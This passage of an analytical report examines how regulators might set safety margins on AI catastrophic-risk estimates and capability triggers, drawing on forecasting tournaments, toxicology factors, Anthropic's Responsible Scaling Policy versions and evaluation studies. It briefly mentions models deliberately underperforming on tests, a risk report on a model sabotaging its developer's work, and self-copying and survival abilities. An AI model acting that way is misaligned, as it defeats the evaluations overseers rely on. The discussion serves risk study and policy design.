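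But both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Underestimating AI progress is the bad direction for a margin on AI risk, because someone who underestimates AI capabilities will tend to underestimate the risk too.

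A regulator also can't pick the forecasters with the best record, because short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in knowledge rather than chance, since *Why do Experts Disagree* found in a survey that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. If so, better information could narrow the spread, although months of paid argument in the tournament did not narrow it.

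Published intervals can also mislead. In the tournament's 95% intervals for total extinction risk, the top is only two to five times the bottom. These intervals describe uncertainty about the median person's forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty, as a reply under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explains. A regulator who read them as the error in the estimate would get a spread below 0.2 and conclude that a factor of two was enough.

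On this evidence, a spread of about 1 is a reasonable working figure for a well-made estimate of catastrophic misuse, though it could easily be higher for biological attacks. A spread of 1 would require a factor of 44 for 95% cover.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A regulator could instead ask each expert for a range and calculate the spread from that, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. More than 40% of the right answers fell outside those ranges.

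Experts working in their own field are not students guessing at trivia, but risk modellers still try to correct for overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies in that range. The ransomware study used the same procedure, with mixed results. The researchers reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's ought to give a wide range. For each expert, they measured the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the others', and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore gave ranges that were hardly wider when their best guesses were far from their colleagues'. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI.

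That check measures consistency with colleagues, so it can't reveal an error that all nine made. The ranges are also limited to an expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". If the risk model omits a way of causing harm, no expert's range allows for it.

Overconfidence greatly increases the factor needed. Suppose analysts report 90% ranges that imply a spread of 0.5, but the truth falls inside such ranges only half the time. The real spread is then about 1.2. The chance that a factor of ten covers the truth drops from 98% to 79%, and the factor needed for 95% coverage rises from 7 to about 100.

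### When the whole argument is wrong

Widening the ranges helps only if the risk model is roughly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event given that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

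In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing. The total probability is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

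Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

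Particle physics has a more extreme case. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the physicists had made a mistake was far greater than that, so we can learn very little from the figure about how safe the collider was.

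In the running example, suppose the analysts think there is a 1 in 20 chance that their risk model is badly wrong, and that the yearly risk would be 1 in 500 if it is. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.95 × 1/50,000, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 1/500. The total is about 1 in 8,400, which is above the tolerance, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

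A multiplier also handles attacks missing from the risk model badly, which is a different problem from a large spread. Suppose the developer adds a safeguard against every attack in its model and cuts the estimate to 1 in 5 million. Ten times that is 1 in 500,000, which passes easily. But if the safeguard does nothing about the attacks that the model left out, the full probability is still slightly above 1 in 10,000. A fixed factor adds less to a smaller estimate, so it gives the least protection where the analysts sound most certain. A regulator could instead add an allowance for flawed arguments to the estimate, so that a lower calculated risk couldn't make the allowance disappear.

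The allowance is itself a guess. If the risk under a flawed model were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, the total would be about 1 in 34,000 and the model would pass without a margin. But the analysts would at least have to state the 1 in 5,000 figure, and others could dispute it.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw is as likely to make the true risk lower as higher. But an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error would raise it. They also answer the worry that no argument can ever be good enough. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone. If two independent assessments in the running example each had a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1 time in 400, and the part of the risk that comes from flawed assessments would shrink from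 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Assessments by two companies that use the same tests and copy the same risk model don't count as independent.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer looked for such allowances in five AI companies' safety frameworks, dated December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks had a process for estimating any probability, including the chance that the company had missed a threat. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, so they would expect an honest estimate to be high. Their finding doesn't depend on that view. Some of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

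### Where the factor of ten comes from

Tenfold factors are better supported in toxicology. In the 1950s, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration suggested dividing the highest dose that doesn't harm test animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. By convention, the 100 is made up of two factors of ten, one to allow for people being more sensitive than the animals and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. The original numbers relied a good deal on judgement, but later researchers could check them by measuring how different species and different people absorb and eliminate a chemical. If regulators have a measured value for a particular chemical, they can now use it to replace part of either factor.

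AI analysts have no such measurements, and a single factor of ten on an AI risk estimate has to cover several unrelated errors. With three independent inputs that each have a spread of 0.5, the factor for 95% cover is about 27. If analysts followed the toxicologists and gave each input its own factor, in this case 6.6 (the 7 in the table, before rounding), the total would be about 290, which is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated. A regulator therefore has to know how the errors are related as well as how big they are.

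### Would a thousandfold factor forbid everything?

At a spread of about 1.8, the factor for 95% cover reaches 1,000. The obvious objection is that nothing could pass with a margin that large. Philosophers call the general version of this problem Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. The tournament supports that for extinction. The median in Grilo's analysis, about 1 in 7,800 a year, exceeds even the invented tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for an attack that kills a thousand people, so it fails without any margin. But this answer doesn't help with the running example, where the estimate is small and the margin decides whether it passes.

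There, a thousandfold factor lowers the acceptance limit to 1 in 10 million. That is within the range that Koessler and colleagues cite for accidents that kill 1,000 people in other industries, but those industries can support such numbers with data. The developer's estimate of 1 in 50,000 is 200 times the new limit, so its safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the risk. With the factor of 44 for a spread of 1, they would have to stop about 89%.

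If the spread is 1.8, there is only a 35% chance that this model's true risk is above the tolerance, so the larger factor would unnecessarily hold back about two out of three models like it. But the others could be far riskier than estimated. Averaged over the whole distribution, with values above 1 counted as 1, the yearly risk is about 1%, or a hundred times the tolerance. A regulator who approves all of these models because most are within the tolerance is accepting that average risk.

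The objection is right about a thousandfold factor applied to every model regardless of the evidence. Even a developer with a weak, well-understood model would have to show a risk below 1 in 10 million, and by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, no single argument can support a number that small. The objection is much weaker against a factor that depends on the evidence, because research that cuts the spread from 1.8 to 1 lowers the factor from about 1,000 to 44.

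Toxicologists have used large safety factors for decades without banning every chemical. Where studies are scarce, the US Environmental Protection Agency has multiplied factors to reach totals as high as 3,000, and its guidance advises against setting a safe dose if the total would be higher. AI regulators could adopt a similar cut-off. If the spread in risk estimates exceeded some limit, they would stop multiplying the estimate, treat the risk as unknown and base the decision on the model's measured capabilities.

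## What does moving the capability trigger earlier achieve?

A regulator who stops multiplying the risk estimate and decides by measured capability can still add a margin by setting the trigger below the capability threshold. This gives the developer time to finish building safeguards before a later model reaches the threshold.

Two delays use up that time. Developers test at intervals, so a model can pass the trigger just after one round of tests and go unnoticed until the next. Then the safeguards take time to build. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, tests come every T years and safeguards take S years. The gap between the trigger and the threshold, or buffer, then has to be a factor of at least

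g^(T + S).

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, tests run every three months and safeguards take four months, effective compute can grow by a factor of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8, before the safeguards are ready. A fourfold buffer, which puts the trigger at a quarter of the threshold's effective compute, is just enough to cover that growth.

A developer that halts training and release as soon as a model reaches the trigger needs a smaller buffer. S drops out of the formula because capability doesn't grow while the engineers work, so the buffer only has to cover the three months between tests, which takes a factor of 1.8. The right buffer size therefore depends partly on whether the developer will stop.

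### How long a fourfold buffer lasts

At tenfold growth a year, effective compute takes about seven months to grow fourfold, so the growth rate matters as much as the size of the buffer. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an example of a normal year in a footnote. Training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. If progress went twice as fast, one year would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold. Anthropic offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements.

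| Growth in effective compute per year | A fourfold buffer lasts | A sixfold buffer lasts | Buffer needed for seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 3.8 |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 13 |

The last row may be closer to the present than it looks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. METR's finding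 is about overall development speed, so translating it into 81-fold growth is a guess. If the guess is right, a buffer that a regulator set to provide seven months' warning now provides less than four.

A buffer fixed as a multiple of effective compute gives less warning when progress speeds up. A regulator could instead fix the lead time in months and have developers recalculate the multiple from the latest growth rate.

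Yearly growth rates are also a poor guide to what happens inside one training run. A run that uses compute at a steady rate reaches a quarter of its total after a quarter of its time, so the last fourfold increase takes the remaining three-quarters, or three months of a four-month run. Unless the developer tests during training, a single large run can cross the whole buffer between one test and the next.

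The time that safeguards take is harder to estimate. Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that it was preparing its next tier of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and first applied them to a model 20 months later, in May 2025. At tenfold growth a year, covering 20 months would take a buffer of about 45-fold. Anthropic might have finished much sooner if it had needed to, so this is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Still, four months looks optimistic for a package that includes new security controls, filters on the model's answers, and red-teaming (having experts try to get past the protections).

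### What the buffer is worth in risk

Comparing a buffer with a margin on the tolerance requires knowing how steeply risk rises with effective compute. A simple assumption is that risk is proportional to effective compute raised to the power b. If the horizontal axis of the graph in the first section shows effective compute in factors of ten, the risk curve is then a straight line with slope b. Setting the trigger at a quarter of the effective compute divides the risk at the trigger by 4^b, which is 2 if b = 0.5, 4 if b = 1 and 16 if b = 2.

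In the running example, the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the new model's estimated risk is a fifth of that.

| b | Risk factor from a fourfold buffer | Estimated risk at the trigger | How far the new model is below the capability threshold, in effective compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 25-fold | Passes |
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 40,000 | 5-fold | Passes |
| 2 | 16 | 1 in 160,000 | 2.2-fold | Needs safeguards |

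The result changes at a b of about 1.16, and nobody has measured b for biological attacks. The model fails only in the case where it is closest to the threshold. At tenfold growth, it is about four months of progress away in that case, compared with more than eight months if b = 1 and almost 17 if b = 0.5. A fixed tenfold cut to the tolerance would have stopped the model in all three cases, because the cut doesn't depend on how soon the next model will be dangerous.

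Once b is known, a buffer is equivalent to some cut in the tolerance, but the two suit different errors. If testers have underestimated the model's capability, perhaps because they didn't draw out everything it could do, a fourfold buffer covers a fourfold mistake however steep the curve is. If analysts have underestimated the risk at every capability level, the cover depends on the slope, b. With the spread of 1 order of magnitude suggested in the last section, a fourfold buffer covers the true risk with a probability of 62% if b = 0.5, 73% if b = 1 and 89% if b = 2. Raising that probability to 95% takes a factor of 44 in risk, which would require a buffer of about 1,900-fold, 44-fold or 6.6-fold respectively. At tenfold growth a year, those buffers would move the trigger earlier by more than three years, 20 months and ten months.

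Some proposals define an early trigger directly in terms of risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests that companies set their ASL-3 threshold, or its equivalent, two orders of magnitude below their ASL-4 threshold. Both thresholds apply to risk before safeguards. A company that puts the higher threshold at 1 in 10,000 a year would put the lower one at 1 in a million. If the slope b is 1, this hundredfold gap in risk corresponds to a hundredfold gap in effective compute, which gives two years of warning at tenfold annual growth. The warning falls to one year if b is 2 and rises to four if b is 0.5. A constant margin in risk therefore gives less warning the faster risk rises, while a constant buffer in effective compute gives the same warning at any slope.

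Raman and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who recommended margins of safety in 2025, also proposed setting limits at "substantial" rather than "severe" levels of harm or capability. Companies can use this verbal scale to set an earlier trigger even if they can't put a number on their risk. But nobody can say how many months lie between a model that gives an attacker substantial help and one that gives severe help. If capabilities are improving quickly, there might be very few.

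### Buffers in company policies

The first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, made the clearest attempt at a numerical buffer. Anthropic designed its tests to "trigger at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

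The buffer was larger than the test interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one round and is four times further along by the next. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the threshold. At tenfold growth a year, this is about two months, which is reasonable for a round of tests but far too short for building safeguards. To allow time for building them, Anthropic promised to stop training if a model reached the trigger before the next level's protections were ready, and to work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the threshold, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, and consider deleting them.

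The sixfold figure lasted 13 months. Anthropic (2026) reports that when it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't confidently predict how far away a threshold was. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it thought the danger was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the number with a general requirement to make informal forecasts. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer, which it called an aspirational goal.

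Anthropic also relaxed the schedule, extending the interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements from three months to six. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and it found that the three-month deadline pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, kept that arrangement. A new model required full testing if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. To keep the existing protections, Anthropic had to show that the model was "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds, but the policy gave no figure for "sufficiently". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

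The running example shows how much depends on that phrase. Suppose a developer with the same fourfold interval clears a model that is just below the capability threshold, so that its risk is about 1 in 10,000. Before the next full test is due, a successor could be almost four times further along. Its risk would be 1 in 5,000 if b = 0.5, 1 in 2,500 if b = 1 and 1 in 625 if b = 2. Anthropic anticipated this problem in a footnote that allowed, but did not require, the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a model was barely below a threshold.

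Version 2.2 also had an earlier trigger for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint, and it considered the more serious thresholds ruled out for any model that hadn't reached it. By the time a model did, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. It would then publish an update and start testing for the full threshold. The checkpoint gave the company time to prepare without having to apply every safeguard at once.

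Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, stopped defining fixed safety levels for future models. The policy now describes thresholds and the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make at each, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The newest version found, 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, has no numerical buffer, but its threshold for automated research leaves some lead time because a forecast can be enough to meet it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

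Google DeepMind's buffer is an alert threshold on its early-warning tests, meant to trigger when a model might reach one of the company's critical capability levels before the next round of testing. The time until that next round is the T in the formula, but without a public number for it, outsiders can't tell whether the alert also leaves time to build safeguards.

### Acting before the proof

Some companies apply safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that this might go on for a substantial period, with models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold but that it couldn't clear. Later in May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without concluding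 that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution.

Requiring safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out moves the trigger earlier by an amount that depends on how good the tests are. Weak tests leave a wide range of models that nobody can clear, so safeguards come early. Better tests narrow that range, so better research gives the developer a smaller margin, as it does with a factor that varies with the evidence. But the margin has no stated size, and the company decides what counts as ruling a capability out.

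Anthropic's experience with automated research shows how much discretion that leaves. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A strict reader of the rule might have treated the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar safety argument, so the company took much of the precaution without declaring the threshold crossed.

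On 2 November 2026, in documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the newer threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. On 10 November it said that it had reached the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

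An early trigger is meant to prompt action on a forecast, but METR's work suggests that Anthropic may have declared its trigger met too late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, and if this is the same threshold that Anthropic declared met in November, the declaration came almost four months late, which is as long as a fourfold buffer lasts at 81-fold growth a year.

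### When capability jumps

Calculating lead time from a growth rate assumes that capability grows smoothly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of its ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in six out of ten.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models. If they were equally able and six of their 20 attempts succeeded, all six successes would come from the later model only about once in 185 times. But failing all ten attempts is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about one time in three, and even a success rate of 25% is hard to exclude. Opus 4.6 may have been closer to completing the attack than its score suggested.

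A long chain of steps can also turn steady improvement at each step into a jump in the overall success rate. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and one failure ends the attempt. If it succeeds 91% of the time at each step, it completes all 32 steps in about 5% of attempts. At 98.4%, it completes them in about 60%. A regulator who had set the trigger at, say, three full completions out of ten would have found the model far below the trigger in February and well past it in April.

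If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by less than 50% in two months, so a correctly placed fourfold buffer would have given plenty of warning. But placing it correctly would have required someone in February to predict, from a score of zero, that a model with less than four times the effective compute could finish the attack. Anthropic gave up on making this kind of prediction in 2024. The difference in effective compute between the two models is also not public. If Mythos Preview was much larger, testing at each fourfold increase during training might have caught the change partway through, which would be a point in favour of compute-based intervals.

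Measuring how many steps of an attack a system completes would also help. In the same simplified model, a system that succeeds 84% of the time at each step completes the whole attack less than once in 200 attempts, but gets through about five steps on average before failing. At 91% it gets through almost ten, and at 98.4% about 25. The average number of steps rises well before the first full completion, so a trigger based on steps gives earlier warning than one based on completions. Developers can do the same for other dangers, for example by testing each stage of growing and spreading a pathogen separately. This works only if they know the stages, because a system that finds a shorter route to the same result could reach the threshold without first passing the stage tests.

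A buffer can't do much about a true jump, where one new technique moves a model from far below the trigger to above the threshold. The developer then has no lead time, so it needs the ability to stop.

### What an early trigger costs

Most alarms from an early trigger will be false when they go off. In the running example, with b = 1 and a spread of 1 order of magnitude, a model that just reaches a fourfold trigger has an estimated risk of 1 in 40,000 and a 27% chance of exceeding the tolerance. Nearly three in four such models are therefore within the tolerance, so the trigger has a poor record when judged one model at a time.

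But a false alarm at a capability trigger is usually just an early alarm. If the effective compute of the developer's models keeps growing tenfold a year, the estimated risk will reach the tolerance about seven months later, and the developer will need the same safeguards then. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees, so running it seven months early would take 3–6% of a year's staff time. Its filters would also turn away some legitimate users, such as biologists, during those months.

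An early trigger does more harm when the threshold itself is in the wrong place. In 2023, Anthropic set ASL-3 to apply to a model that succeeded on half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A year later, it concluded that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Under the original policy, if a trigger turned out to be more than sixfold too early and the model wasn't near the threshold, Anthropic could write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. This is sensible, but it allows a company to respond to a model reaching a trigger by moving the trigger, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a pause is costing the company money.

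That pressure is the most serious drawback, because an early trigger requires action while the danger is still hypothetical and competitors may be ignoring it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what other developers did. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development as needed in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead in highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

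People disagree about how much this gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the rewrite in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. These points can both be true, since a company can keep the right to change a promise and still mislead people who didn't expect it to. If the developer might not stop, S goes back into the buffer formula. With tests every three months, tenfold annual growth and safeguards that take a year, the buffer then has to be about 18-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

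An 18-fold buffer that required full safeguards would set off far more false alarms and be even harder to defend against commercial pressure. An early trigger is less burdensome if the demands are spread over several triggers. The checkpoint in version 2.2 did this for automated research, and Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections. A regulator might put a first trigger 40-fold below the capability threshold, about 19 months ahead at tenfold annual growth, and require only more frequent tests and a funded plan for building the safeguards. A second trigger, fourfold below the threshold, would require the developer to switch on the safeguards. The first trigger would go off for many models that turn out to be harmless, but a developer has much less reason to fight a demand for a plan than a demand to stop.

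## Where does the elicitation gap belong?

The elicitation gap, the capability that testing fails to draw out of a model, belongs mostly on the capability axis. Testers should correct for the part they can measure before anyone adds a margin, and a lower trigger should allow for the rest. How much they can measure depends on why the test fell short.

Testers may miss something the model can already do, because they prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped it too early. The EU's code gives this under-elicitation as a reason for a margin. More effort would have revealed the missed capability, so testers can work out how much they tend to miss by trying harder on a sample of tasks.

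Users may also get more out of a model months after its release than anyone could on the day of the test, by building better tools for it or fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a particular job). METR (2024) suggested a safety margin for these later gains. The gains could come from the developer before the next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if those outsiders steal the model's weights. Nobody can measure such gains in advance, so someone has to forecast them.

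Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which Raman and colleagues list among the reasons evaluators may underestimate dangerous capabilities. No numerical margin bounds this error, because a deliberately low score can be any distance below the model's true capability.

### How much do tests miss?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured post-training improvements by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C. In one case, GPT-3.5 outscored a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming benchmark when a program let it try out its code, reflect on the results and search for better solutions. GPT-4 was trained with about ten times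 as much compute, so the gain was more than 10.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single cheap technique could therefore use up a fourfold buffer. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single number. The gains also varied by task. One kind of fine-tuning improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it didn't help on many other language tasks.

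These figures are historical. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers get much of that improvement without trying. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether METR was losing performance by using simple scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and connect it to tools. Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products for their own models, did no better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Scaffolds may matter more in cybersecurity. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of cyber vulnerabilities.

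The best recent measurements concern the test budget, which is usually a limit on how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model can read and write before testers stop it. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

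In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) then tested whether this holds outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, five times per task in each of two conditions. The models could submit answers repeatedly in both conditions, but they learned whether each answer was right in only one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
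|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied so much between models that the standard deviations of the two largest average gains are almost as large as the averages themselves, and the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems. Gains were small on the software benchmarks because their budgets were already generous, and on HealthBench because scores levelled off within a small budget.

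McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's cyber results. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the simulated 32-step attack described in the last section, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed to complete the attack in ten attempts, so those failures may partly reflect the token limit. A model counted as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. The other two models had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

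AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, measured in skilled human time. For the newest models on the short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget misses more of a model's capability with each generation.

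A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which already brings out most of the easily reached capability. The guess covers only elicitation with the same token budget as in training. AISI's results are compatible with it because they come from much larger budgets than testers normally allow.

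### Correcting the bias before adding a margin

The lognormal model in the section on tenfold factors treats an estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. But elicitation errors usually make it too low, because testers can easily miss an ability that a model has but can hardly draw out one that it lacks. An estimate can still be too high if the model saw the test questions during training, or if testers gave it help that an attacker wouldn't have, such as feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it didn't. An attacker who can run code to see whether it works also gets that feedback, but someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks for it.

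Testing mostly understates what a model can do, though, so a margin that has to absorb this error is partly used up before anything unexpected happens. Suppose a regulator requires a tenfold factor, and a model just passes with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that testing has understated the model's effective compute fivefold, which is modest by the standards of Davidson and colleagues, and that all the other errors together have a spread of one order of magnitude.

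| How risk rises with effective compute | Risk understated by | Risk after correcting the gap | What is left of the tenfold factor | Chance that it covers the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No gap) | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| With the square root | 2.2 | 1 in 45,000 | 4.5 | 74% |
| In proportion | 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 62% |
| With the square | 25 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4 | 35% |

If risk is proportional to effective compute, the gap uses up a factor of 5 of the tenfold margin and leaves a factor of 2 for everything else. If risk rises with the square of effective compute, the gap multiplies risk by 25, which exceeds the margin, so a model whose estimate is a tenth of the tolerance has 2.5 times the risk the regulator accepts. The model in the running example, with its estimate of 1 in 50,000, would have a risk of 1 in 10,000 in the proportional case, which is the tolerance, and 1 in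 2,000 in the squared case.

So the correction has to come before the margin, as it does in a laboratory. The testers either run the model again with more tokens and better tools or add a measured allowance to its capability score. Both move the model to the right on the graph, so the analysts read the risk at the higher capability, and the whole tenfold factor is left for unknown errors.

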